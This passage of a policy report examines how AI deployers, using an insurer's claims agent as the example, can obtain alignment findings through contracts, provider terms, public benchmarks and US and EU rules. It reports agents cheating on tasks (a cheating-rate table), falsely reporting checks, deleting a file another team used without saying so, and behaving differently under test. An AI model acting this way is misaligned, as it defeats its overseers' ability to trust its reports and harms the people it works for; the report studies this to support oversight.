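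Delay can have the same effect when the cost of leaving stays at $4 million. Suppose the $7 million loss builds up steadily and the insurer discovers the trait halfway through. Leaving then would save only the remaining $3.5 million, which is less than the cost of leaving. The insurer would do better to stay and accept the remaining loss, unless it could find a cheaper way to limit the damage.

Exit costs vary widely. Under standard API terms, an insurer can stop using a model at once, so most of its costs come from rebuilding the connection to its claims system, testing a replacement, and perhaps rehiring the staff who used to do the work. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, the consultant Sweeney (2026) argues that switching becomes more expensive because customers keep building on a product before anyone notices its faults. Sweeney also warns that buyers lose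 bargaining power once they sign.

Even stopping an agent may take longer than its owner expects. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

However, many buyers do switch. Nearly half of those in the G2 survey had changed software providers to get better AI features, and Fortune (2026) published a survey in which many business users doubted that they would renew even tools they used every day. If a tool is easy to replace, late disclosure may do the buyer little harm. The case for early disclosure is stronger for an agent that handles payments and has replaced an established process. In either case, some information can only arrive after the contract is signed, for instance when the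 provider replaces the model.

### What a contract adds to published system cards

Several large providers publish detailed system cards, and much of what outsiders know about their models' misconduct comes from these cards. A buyer planning a low-risk use of a well-documented model probably shouldn't bargain for information it can download.

A provider decides what to publish and can later change that decision. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on the information they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The fall does not mean that every company disclosed less, because the index changed some of its questions and added companies between editions. AI21 Labs, for example, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. But a deployer planning to use a provider's models for five years cannot assume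 that the provider will remain as open as it is today.

Interpretability evidence is especially scarce. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but fewer than 20% gave details about interpretability. A deployer that wants this evidence will usually have to ask for it.

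A contract can specify which findings the deployer must receive and by what date. It can also cover results that the provider is unwilling to publish. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could use public-records requests to obtain anything sent to a public agency. A confidentiality clause between two private companies removes much of that worry.

But a customer with a contractual right to the information may still not get it. *Fairness Theatre* warns that technical complexity and restricted access often make a public buyer's audit rights ineffective. Some vendors in the FactSheet study, like the insurer's integrator, had built on other companies' models and could not answer questions about training. A provider may also refuse to negotiate with a small customer.

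Sweeney raises a different difficulty, that a contract compensates a customer only after the damage is done. The compensation may also be small, since a liability cap can limit it to a year's fees. This is a good reason not to rely on damages alone, and it strengthens the case for making disclosure a condition of signing, because the insurer can then refuse the model before suffering any loss.

### Independent public tests

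Outside testers decide for themselves which results to publish. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of AI models. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan has tested 20 models on this benchmark. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the following results.

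| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results weaken the case for contractual disclosure in one respect. A buyer choosing between the models at the top and bottom of this table can learn something important about them for free, without any provider's cooperation, and the differences are large enough to affect the choice.

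The results are much less useful for telling similar models apart or for finding rare faults. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. An average can also hide a problem confined to one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Gray Swan publishes results for each of the 11 environments it used, so a deployer can look for the one closest to its own work. But the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes that comparison harder.

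A model that scores well on one hazard may score poorly on another. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating but were among the strongest against prompt injection. The tracker also appeared about three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, too late for a customer that signed on release day.

Gray Swan is also not fully independent of the companies it tests. It pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes. It tests released models, and the results cannot show what happened in training. A buyer can use them to decide what to ask the provider, starting with the scenarios in which the model did worst.

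### The provider's own safeguards

A provider may argue that the customer does not need the findings because the provider has already acted on them by training the model to behave better, filtering dangerous requests and monitoring use. Customers accept similar assurances about many other products. This assurance may be enough if the agent only drafts letters and a human approves each one.

The case for relying on the provider's filters is less convincing for an agent that acts alone, because whether an action is wrong often depends on facts that only the deployer has. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Deleting files was part of the job, so a general filter for dangerous requests would probably not have blocked it. Similarly,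 a provider's filter has no access to an insurer's rule that someone must check a policy's exclusions before any payment is made.

On some cloud platforms, the provider usually cannot see customers' traffic. The most dependable controls in these cases are those the deployer or its integrator sets, such as restricted permissions, payment limits and separate checks of the agent's work. An insurer that knows that the model sometimes reports checks it never made can have its claims system verify that each check was made before releasing a payment. Without that information, the insurer may accept the agent's report as proof.

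## What commercial contracts give deployers by default

A provider's standard terms give the insurer no right to learn whether the model reports checks it never made, and some ways of trying to find out may break the contract. The insurer can still ask questions, run tests the contract doesn't forbid, and negotiate a promise of disclosure. It needs the provider's permission to run a forbidden test, and a promise to hand over documents would not give it that permission.

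### The terms of three providers

Providers often revise their terms. OpenAI's terms in the table below come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks online terms, OpenAI updated the agreement that December and changed five of its 215 sentences in June 2026. Anthropic's terms are those on its website in late November 2026. SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence) now sells xAI's Grok models, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 27 October.

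| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to share alignment findings | None | None | None |
| Warranty of quality | None; service "as is" | Service will materially match its documentation | Service will materially match its documentation |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden | Forbidden, including model extraction | Forbidden for confidential information, which includes the models |
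| Publishing test results | No specific clause | A separate publication policy applies | Performance information is confidential |
| Changes to the model | No promise to keep a version or announce a change | Notice if a change materially reduces functionality | No promise to keep a version or announce a change |
| Who may see the provider's confidential information | Staff, agents and advisers who need it | Affiliates, staff, contractors and agents who need it | Staff, contractors, advisers and a few others who need it |
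| Usual liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

A large buyer may be able to replace some of these terms in a signed order form, and government buyers sometimes have clauses that override them.

### No duty to tell the customer

OpenAI's agreement gives customers one useful right to documents. Once a year, on written request, OpenAI must supply the latest report from an independent auditor on its security policies and controls. The agreement contains nothing similar for alignment. A buyer could ask OpenAI to add its alignment assessments to the same clause, which might be easier to negotiate than a new right.

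Customers more often have a duty to provide information than AI providers do. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. SpaceXSI's customers must report any suspected breach of its usage restrictions and help investigate it. Once a year, the French provider Mistral AI can check that customers who run its models on their own machines are complying with its terms, through an audit that gives it access to their premises and computer systems.

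Providers also make the customer responsible for supervising the model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require customers who use its agentic features to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". How much oversight is appropriate depends partly on how often the model misbehaves, and OpenAI knows more about that than its customers do. An insurer without this information could have staff review every payment, which would use up much of the saving from automation, or review a sample without knowing whether it is large enough.

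Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) contain the clearest duty to inform customers about a model. A customer building a model into its own system can request the information it needs for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of that model. Mistral must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. This duty reflects the EU's AI Act and applies only as far as AI law requires.

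An insurer building its claims agent on a Mistral model could use this clause to ask how often the model reports checks it has not made, which is plausibly a limitation relevant to the agent. But the request has to be "sufficiently precise", which favours customers who already suspect a particular fault. A general question about whether Mistral has found anything worrying may not qualify. Mistral can also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and it could describe an unpublished test result as either.

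Providers can also remove rights from their standard terms. Mistral's November 2025 terms let a customer object to a harmful update and stay on the old terms for up to 12 months. Under the revised commercial terms, in force since 25 September 2026, a customer who dislikes an update can usually only stop using the service before it takes effect, according to ConductAtlas. An order form signed by both sides offers more protection under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, because later changes to the standard terms generally do not affect it, although they do apply to features launched afterwards.

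### Limits on what the customer can find out

Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how it is built. OpenAI's definition includes model extraction, which means copying a model by collecting its answers, and any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its systems. Running 500 old claims through an agent and recording what it pays would not normally count as reverse engineering. In fact, all three providers make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit the customer's purposes.

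Trying to make a model reveal reasoning that its provider hides is riskier. None of the three agreements mentions hidden reasoning by name, but OpenAI's customers may not extract data from the service except in permitted ways, and OpenAI could argue that this restriction covers hidden reasoning. A deployer investigating why its agent skipped a check may therefore have the agent's answer and action log, but no permitted way to get the hidden reasoning.

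The ban on reverse engineering makes little difference to the interpretability evidence an API customer can gather, because the customer cannot access the model's internal computations anyway. Customers who receive the weights can examine those computations but face other restrictions. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require them to protect the weights at least as strictly as their own sensitive information. A customer that wanted an outside laboratory to examine the model would probably need Mistral's consent.

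OpenAI also forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". This could be a problem for a deployer that wants to test whether a claimant can steer its agent with instructions hidden in a document. A successful attack on the deployer's own agent might also get past OpenAI's safeguards. Since OpenAI can suspend a customer that violates the agreement, the deployer should get written permission before any serious red-teaming.

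The July 2026 version of Google Cloud's service terms allows customers to run benchmark tests themselves but not to permit a third party to do so. It is debatable whether a search for misconduct counts as a benchmark test, but a cautious customer would assume that it does. On that reading, the insurer could test a Google model with its own staff but would need Google's consent to hire a specialist. This is a serious restriction for a company whose staff have never looked for cheating in an agent's logs.

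Google also sets two conditions for publishing results. The customer must include everything others need to replicate the test, and must let Google benchmark the customer's own public products and publish the results. The replication condition is good scientific practice, but an insurer that had tested the agent on real claims could not meet it without releasing policyholders' private information. To publish, the insurer would have to build a second test from invented claims. The benchmarking clause still applies after the contract ends.

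SpaceXSI's terms restrict the sharing of results by automatically treating "performance information relating to the Services" as confidential. Suppose the insurer measures how often a Grok model cheats and wants to warn other insurers. The insurer owns the model's outputs, and the confidentiality clause exempts information that a customer develops independently without using SpaceXSI's confidential information. But SpaceXSI could argue that the cheating rate is performance information and that the insurer used SpaceXSI's confidential technology to measure it. The insurer would need legal advice before sharing its own measurement.

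Limits are even tighter for previews, the early versions that let buyers learn about a model before its general release and before they depend on it. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may normally use these products only for evaluation and testing, and they may not disclose the output to third parties without Google's written permission. A buyer that saw odd behaviour in a preview would need that permission before sending the transcript to an outside expert.

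### Model changes, warranties and liability

A provider with the right to change its model can make a customer's test results obsolete. OpenAI may update its services periodically and must notify customers if an update materially reduces functionality. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving. A new version that completes more tasks but cheats more often has not clearly lost functionality, so the customer might receive no notice.

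Five business days would also be too short for a thorough test. The insurer would need 125 people working full time to complete the 5,000 hours of review for 30,000 claims in that period. In practice, it would have to decide on much weaker evidence.

OpenAI warrants that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation, which it defines to cover any documentation it gives the customer or makes publicly available. A customer could argue that this includes system cards. But system cards mostly report what testers observed, so if a card reports that the model sometimes cheats, a model that cheats still conforms to it. The warranty would be more useful if the card contained a firm statement, such as that the model cannot use a tool the customer has switched off.

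SpaceXSI gives a similar warranty, but its conditions suit conventional software better than a model with rare faults. The customer must report a fault within 30 days of discovering it and provide the information SpaceXSI reasonably requests to reproduce it. If the model makes a false report once in 10,000 completions, the customer may be unable to reproduce the fault on demand. The warranty also excludes faults that result from products the customer builds on the model, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether the model or the claims agent was responsible. If SpaceXSI accepts that there is a fault, it can try to correct the fault or let the customer end the contract with a refund of unused fees.

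Liability caps are lower for previews. Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to the lesser of $1,000 and the past year's fees. Google limits its liability for previews to the lesser of $25,000 and its usual cap, and OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. An insurer that runs its pilot on a preview model therefore bears almost all of the risk when it knows least about the model.

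OpenAI's usual liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI's terms make the same exceptions and add fraud. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, although the law may impose one. These exceptions could help a customer if a provider lied about a finding. They help less if the provider stayed silent, because the customer would first have to show that the provider had a duty to speak.

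### System cards, trust portals and confidential documents

Providers also publish or share information that their contracts do not require, of which system cards are the most useful for alignment. But a customer has no contractual right to a system card just because the provider published one for an earlier model. All three agreements contain an entire-agreement clause, which limits the contract to the documents it names or incorporates. Anthropic's clause lists its usage policy, data-processing terms and pricing page, among others, but not its system cards. Anthropic could publish a much shorter card for its next model without breaching these terms, though a law might require more.

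Entire-agreement clauses also apply to what a salesperson tells the buyer before signing. OpenAI's agreement supersedes earlier written and oral communications. SpaceXSI's clause prevents supplier forms and other documents that the customer presents from having any legal effect on the agreement, even if SpaceXSI signs them. SpaceXSI's answers to an alignment questionnaire from the insurer may therefore be informative, but they do not become terms of the contract. The insurer should have the important answers copied into a document that both sides sign as part of the agreement.

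A trust portal is a website where a provider keeps documents for customers' security, legal and purchasing teams. In early December 2026, Anthropic described its Trust & Compliance Center as the central resource for security certifications, audit reports and other compliance documents. It gave the example of the SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses how well a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such a report can help the insurer judge whether its policyholders' data will be safe with Anthropic, but not whether Claude will use a password it found in a policyholder's file. Anthropic's description does not mention alignment evidence.

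A provider may be willing to share more under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises to keep information secret. A buyer may need an NDA before it signs the main contract. Afterwards, the confidentiality clause in the standard terms usually serves the same purpose. Both govern what happens to information the provider chooses to share, but neither obliges it to share anything.

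Confidentiality terms can make a shared finding less useful. Anthropic's customers must promptly destroy its confidential information on request, except for backups and copies that the law requires them to keep. An insurer that relied on an unpublished alignment report could therefore lose its record of why it trusted the agent. SpaceXSI lets customers keep archive copies for legal and audit purposes, but it disclaims any warranty that its confidential information is accurate or complete. A customer that leaks the information can owe more than the usual liability cap, while SpaceXSI faces no liability above the cap for a careless error in it.

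The insurer can turn any of these documents into a contractual right by having the contract refer to it. An order form could require the provider to supply a system card for each new version and confirm that the card is accurate. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the order form ranks above every other contract document, so it is the natural place for such a promise. But OpenAI's November 2026 service terms override the customer's agreement if the two conflict. A buyer should therefore have the order form state that its disclosure terms prevail over both the agreement and the service terms.

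### What state governments sign

Many government contracts are public, unlike most negotiated contracts between companies. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) categorised 3,771 provisions from 215 contracts for AI systems in Utah, California and Florida.

| Type of provision | Share of provisions |
|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as indemnification | 77% |
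| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties | 5.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% |

The transparency share comes to about 200 provisions, an average of slightly less than one per contract, though some contracts may have several and others none. The memo does not identify the remaining 12% or so of provisions.

These figures suggest that buying on behalf of a state does not by itself produce detailed disclosure terms. They are weak evidence of how much information the states can get, because one broad audit right could provide more than ten minor reporting duties, yet the ten duties would count for more in a tally of provisions. The transparency category also combines different kinds of provisions, and a right to audit a vendor's invoices would reveal nothing about a model's behaviour. Kim and Kesari do not report how many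 provisions concern alignment.

Kim and Kesari describe the work as ongoing and do not explain how they classified the provisions. Their percentages come from 215 contracts, although their introduction refers to "thousands" and they later mention identifying more than 1,000 in the three states. They do not explain how they chose the 215. The 5.3% figure is therefore a rough indication for this sample, not an estimate for all state contracts.

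The 215 contracts may not be independent of one another either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center compiled a separate collection of 621 state AI contracts, and more than four in five came through a cooperative purchasing programme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. Utah led many of these negotiations. If the 215 contracts include many such agreements, a few sets of negotiators may have determined much of the result. A good disclosure clause in one lead state's contract could then also spread quickly. The average contract among the 621 lasted seven years, long enough for a provider to replace its model many times.

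Kim and Kesari use Michigan's unemployment agency to show the harm that missing terms can cause. Between 2013 and 2015, its automated fraud-detection system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. According to the memo, neither the system's original contract nor its replacement's meaningfully provided for algorithmic transparency or independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari believe that such clauses could have revealed the system's 93% false-positive rate earlier. This is plausible because a fault that common would show up in a small sample of cases. But the clauses would have helped only if the agency had used them and acted on the results.

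### What Microsoft negotiated with OpenAI

An exceptionally strong customer can obtain much more. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied much of its computing power and gained rights to use its technology in Microsoft products. Even so, the two companies appear to have disagreed about what OpenAI had to explain. In March 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had complained to OpenAI on a video call in autumn 2024. He said OpenAI had not provided documentation of how it had made its o1 model reason through a problem before answering.

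The report suggests that a broad right to a company's technology can leave room for argument about a particular document, though it does not establish that OpenAI breached the contract. A customer that wants a written account of how a model reasons would do better to name that account in the contract and set a delivery date.

The companies announced revised terms in October 2025. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research would end after 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The announcement defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems.

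This definition may not cover alignment findings. Unlike a training technique, which is clearly a method, a record showing that a model cheated in 4% of its tests is a result. Access to the models would let Microsoft run many tests of its own, on a scale few other deployers could match. An ordinary insurer could not realistically negotiate rights to a provider's research, but it does not need them. It can ask to see the results of tests on the model it is buying, a much narrower right that the provider can grant without revealing how it trained the model.

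## Duties to hand over documents

A document duty specifies who must supply which information, to whom, and by when. Governments have written the most detailed published examples, some as buyers and some as regulators. A private deployer can borrow their wording but should do so carefully, because none of the drafters was mainly worried about an agent exceeding its permissions. The American procurement rules came from a dispute over political bias and a wish to protect government data. The EU wanted companies that build on a model to know enough to obey the law, and California and New York were concerned about catastrophes.

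### The federal lists in M-26-04

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explains how agencies should write these principles into their contracts.

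Whenever an agency invites offers for an LLM, it must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a channel for feedback on outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

The request comes at a good time, before the agency has chosen a product. But only the card is likely to contain alignment findings, and Vought leaves its contents largely to the developer. The memorandum says cards outline "all essential information" and often include training summaries, identified risks, mitigations and benchmark scores. Vought also accepts that few vendors produce all three types of card. A vendor with a short data card and nothing on the model's behaviour could argue that it had answered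 the request. An agency buying Claude would receive a long and candid system card, but Anthropic already publishes that card on its website.

An agency that needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for an enhanced set of documents in four groups. The first, on training and configuration, includes steps that affect the accuracy of answers, standing instructions on handling disputed questions, the kinds of output that filters block, and any training done outside the United States. The second covers the methods and results of bias tests, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. The third covers the controls the product gives its customers, such as tools for comparing models or making a model cite its sources. The fourth applies if the vendor did not develop the model, and covers what the vendor has added, such as filters, system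 prompts or further training.

That last item would be useful to any deployer. An insurer, for example, needs to know whether its integrator has changed the model's instructions before it relies on the provider's test results. The rest of the enhanced list is less useful for alignment, because Vought tells agencies to limit additional requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. The table applies both lists to the kinds of finding that would matter to a claims agent's owner.

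| Finding | Minimum list | Enhanced list |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents answers to factual questions | If the card reports it | Yes, through accuracy and honesty benchmarks |
| It reports checks it never made | If the card reports it | Arguably, as a matter of honesty |
| It uses a password nobody gave it | If the card reports it | No |
| It cheats on tasks when a shortcut is available | If the card reports it | No |
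| It recognises tests and behaves differently in them | If the card reports it | Only if this affects a bias or honesty score |
| Its internal computations indicate that it knew it was breaking a rule | If the card reports it | No |

The "arguably" in the table is generous. Vought says honesty benchmarks compare a model's performance on ambiguous and straightforward questions. A model could do well on both and still tell its user, at the end of a long task, that it had verified a document it never opened. The list also includes red teaming, but as a way to guard against biased output. Nothing on the list would require a vendor to report that its model had broken out of a sandbox.

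A footnote lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided that the solicitation includes the relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore score vendors on how fully their cards cover misaligned behaviour. This rewards disclosure without requiring it, and it works only if several vendors are competing. For high-impact uses, an agency may do better to rely on OMB's general memorandum on buying AI, which ties documentation to the risks of the use rather than to political neutrality.

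Vought also advises agencies, where practicable, not to make vendors disclose sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". Most buyers lose very little by following this advice, because a provider can report a cheating rate, the number of trials behind it and a description of the method without revealing anything about the weights. The advice matters more to an agency with its own interpretability researchers, who would need the weights, or access to the model's internal computations, to check the provider's readings.

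The memorandum also does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there where they can. It exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should check these models themselves. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. If it lapses, disclosure terms in existing contracts would normally remain binding, but agencies would no longer have to include them in new ones.

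Buying through a reseller, platform or integrator is a bigger problem because, as Vought acknowledges, the information available then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through that company. Agencies should take this into account when they apply the requirements. In effect, a reseller may be able to satisfy the memorandum with less than the developer could have supplied, so agencies can receive quite different documents for the same model depending on who sold it.

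### The General Services Administration's clause

M-26-04 sets out what agencies should ask for, but a vendor's obligations come from the contract it signs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard clause to set those obligations. The clause is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001 in GSA's acquisition regulation.

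GSA published a first draft of the clause on 6 March. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to insert the clause in all solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Fox Rothschild (2026) pointed out that it could have applied to both new and existing contracts on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated terms. GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until 3 August. It issued the final text at the end of September.

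The final clause is a class deviation, an approved departure from an agency's published regulation for a whole category of contracts. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may use the new wording immediately and must use it from the effective date, which was 19 October 2026 for this clause. The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation after a formal rulemaking. Officers may choose to add the clause to an existing contract, but the regulation calls for "appropriate consideration", so the government would normally have to give the contractor something in return.

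The clause covers purchases in which LLM functions are a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of the model. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, this includes chatbots, agents and LLM-enabled office tools. The June draft had exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The final clause generally does not cover a contractor that uses a model only for its own internal work.

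#### What the contractor must hand over

The document provisions changed with each version. The June draft required contractors to supply, on request, documents showing that they complied with the clause. PolicyRisk's summary, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), lists system cards, "decision logic" and transparency materials as examples. That list is broader than M-26-04's minimum list, but contractors had to produce these documents only to show compliance, and the clause did not prohibit cheating on tasks or exceeding permissions as such.

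The June draft also let contractors disclose too late for a buyer to make an informed choice. A contractor had 30 days after the award to disclose whether anyone had modified the model to comply with foreign law, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). If the contract set no date for identifying the models themselves, the contractor had 120 days after work began, according to PolicyRisk's summary. An agency could have used a system for almost four months before learning which model it ran on. A private buyer that borrows from the draft should require both disclosures before signature.

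The final version removed most references to the Unbiased AI Principles, but Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to those principles. A contracting officer could use this to ask how a vendor tested its model's truthfulness. The officer would have to interpret "truth-seeking" quite broadly to request a record of the model guessing passwords. The clause also gives the government the right to run its own assessments, including for safety, which may uncover more misconduct than the documentation would.

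The final clause contains a more promising duty covering agents. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes paragraph (f), which requires the contractor to make available a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions. The summary also covers which model handled each step, which sources the system retrieved and which human reviewers had access. The agency must be able to obtain the summary through a documented API, with an audit trail for administrators.

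An insurer could use such a record to catch the fault it worries about most, which is an agent reporting that it checked a policy's exclusions when it never opened the policy. But the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can offer an interim substitute while it makes its best efforts to build the capability. Zava advises retrieving one of these summaries during the pilot to see what is missing.

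The clause, as quoted by Zava, also describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the March draft had asked for summaries of the model's intermediate reasoning steps. The correction is sensible because reasoning traces can be incomplete, a summary would lose still more, and a log of actions is easier to verify. But the log does not explain why the agent skipped the check, and no part of paragraph (f), as Zava describes it, would give the agency interpretability evidence.

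#### The trade-secret exclusion

GSA's March draft contained no protection for a contractor's technical secrets. Under the June draft, the contractor would not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

Source code and weights are well defined, and a deployer can usually do without them, but "trade secrets" is a much broader category. Under American federal law, information can qualify if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A provider could argue that an unpublished cheating rate meets both conditions, since competitors could use it in sales pitches. Courts have sometimes protected "negative know-how", the knowledge of what does not work, and a record of failed attempts to train away an unwanted behaviour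 seems similar. Even if the argument fails, a provider can use it to delay disclosure while the two sides negotiate.

It is unclear whether the exclusion survived into the final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the main changes since June and does not mention the exclusion's removal. This is only weak evidence that it remains, because news reports leave things out. GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison, and Koses suggests that readers use AI tools to compare the old and new wording. A company drafting its own contract should not copy the June exclusion on the assumption that it is settled federal practice.

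#### Which companies the duty reaches

The final clause requires fewer companies to accept its terms than the June draft did. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the draft would have extended the duties down the entire supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. GSA's final definition of a subcontractor covers only firms that process, transmit or handle government data.

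This makes sense for a clause about safeguarding data but is awkward for alignment findings, because the developer holds those whether or not it sees a customer's data. A provider that cannot see customers' traffic on a cloud platform may fall outside the flow-down. The agency's contractor would still have to use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, but would have no clear right to the developer's test results. A private contract should place the duty to hand over documents on whoever tested the model.

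When the GSA's AI contract clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, click-through agreements and other commercial terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This feature is worth copying without changes, but a private insurer gets this priority only if it negotiates for it.

### Who receives what under EU law

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies to hand over certain documents, so the recipients do not have to bargain for them. But it entitles regulators, companies that build on a model and organisations that use the finished system to different information, and the organisations that use the system get the least about the model.

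Article 53(1)(b) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes all the large language models discussed so far. They must prepare documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations and enable these companies to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

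- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system that can include it;
- its acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training data and how the provider selected it.

This list includes no test results, so an engineer could build a working product from it without learning anything about how the model behaves. The general requirement is more helpful because Annex XII is only a minimum, so an integrator can argue that the provider must also disclose a limitation such as the model's tendency to report checks it never ran. The provider can answer that the Act protects its trade secrets, and the Act does not state how to weigh that protection against the duty to disclose.

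The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Its Model Documentation Form is a template for recording facts about the model, and each entry shows whether the information is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies further down the supply chain. Providers that sign the Code must give those companies the entries meant for them. They must also answer requests for further information needed to understand the model, normally within 14 days. The deadline in Mistral AI's terms comes from this requirement.

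The form's entries for integrators broadly follow Annex XII and do not make alignment tests a routine disclosure. Integrators have to ask for anything beyond those entries, so one that wants alignment findings should send a specific written request naming the behaviour, the model version and the type of test.

Regulators are entitled to evidence that integrators lack. Under Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, the provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the documentation includes evaluation results, the method for identifying limitations, and descriptions of adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each such model, covering risks that include loss of control. The Act binds the authorities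 to confidentiality, so an insurer could not obtain these files just by asking the authorities for them. The Code provides for published summaries of the safety reports only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

#### An organisation that only uses the system

If a system is "high-risk" under the Act, the company that built it must supply instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must cover the system's accuracy, the limits of its performance, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that buys a tool for screening job applicants would receive these instructions, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

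These instructions can be incomplete even if the company that wrote them is honest. The developer of a recruitment tool, for example, may have received only the Annex XII information about the underlying model. It can test its own product, but both the developer and the employer could remain unaware of a general limitation that the model's provider saw only in training.

The high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home insurance or the settlement of home insurance claims. The home insurer would therefore probably have no right to these instructions in the EU. It could request the Annex XII information itself if it counted as the agent's provider under the Act. A company can count as the provider if it commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even if an integrator did the programming. If the insurer instead bought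 a finished claims product from a software firm, the right to request the information would belong to that firm.

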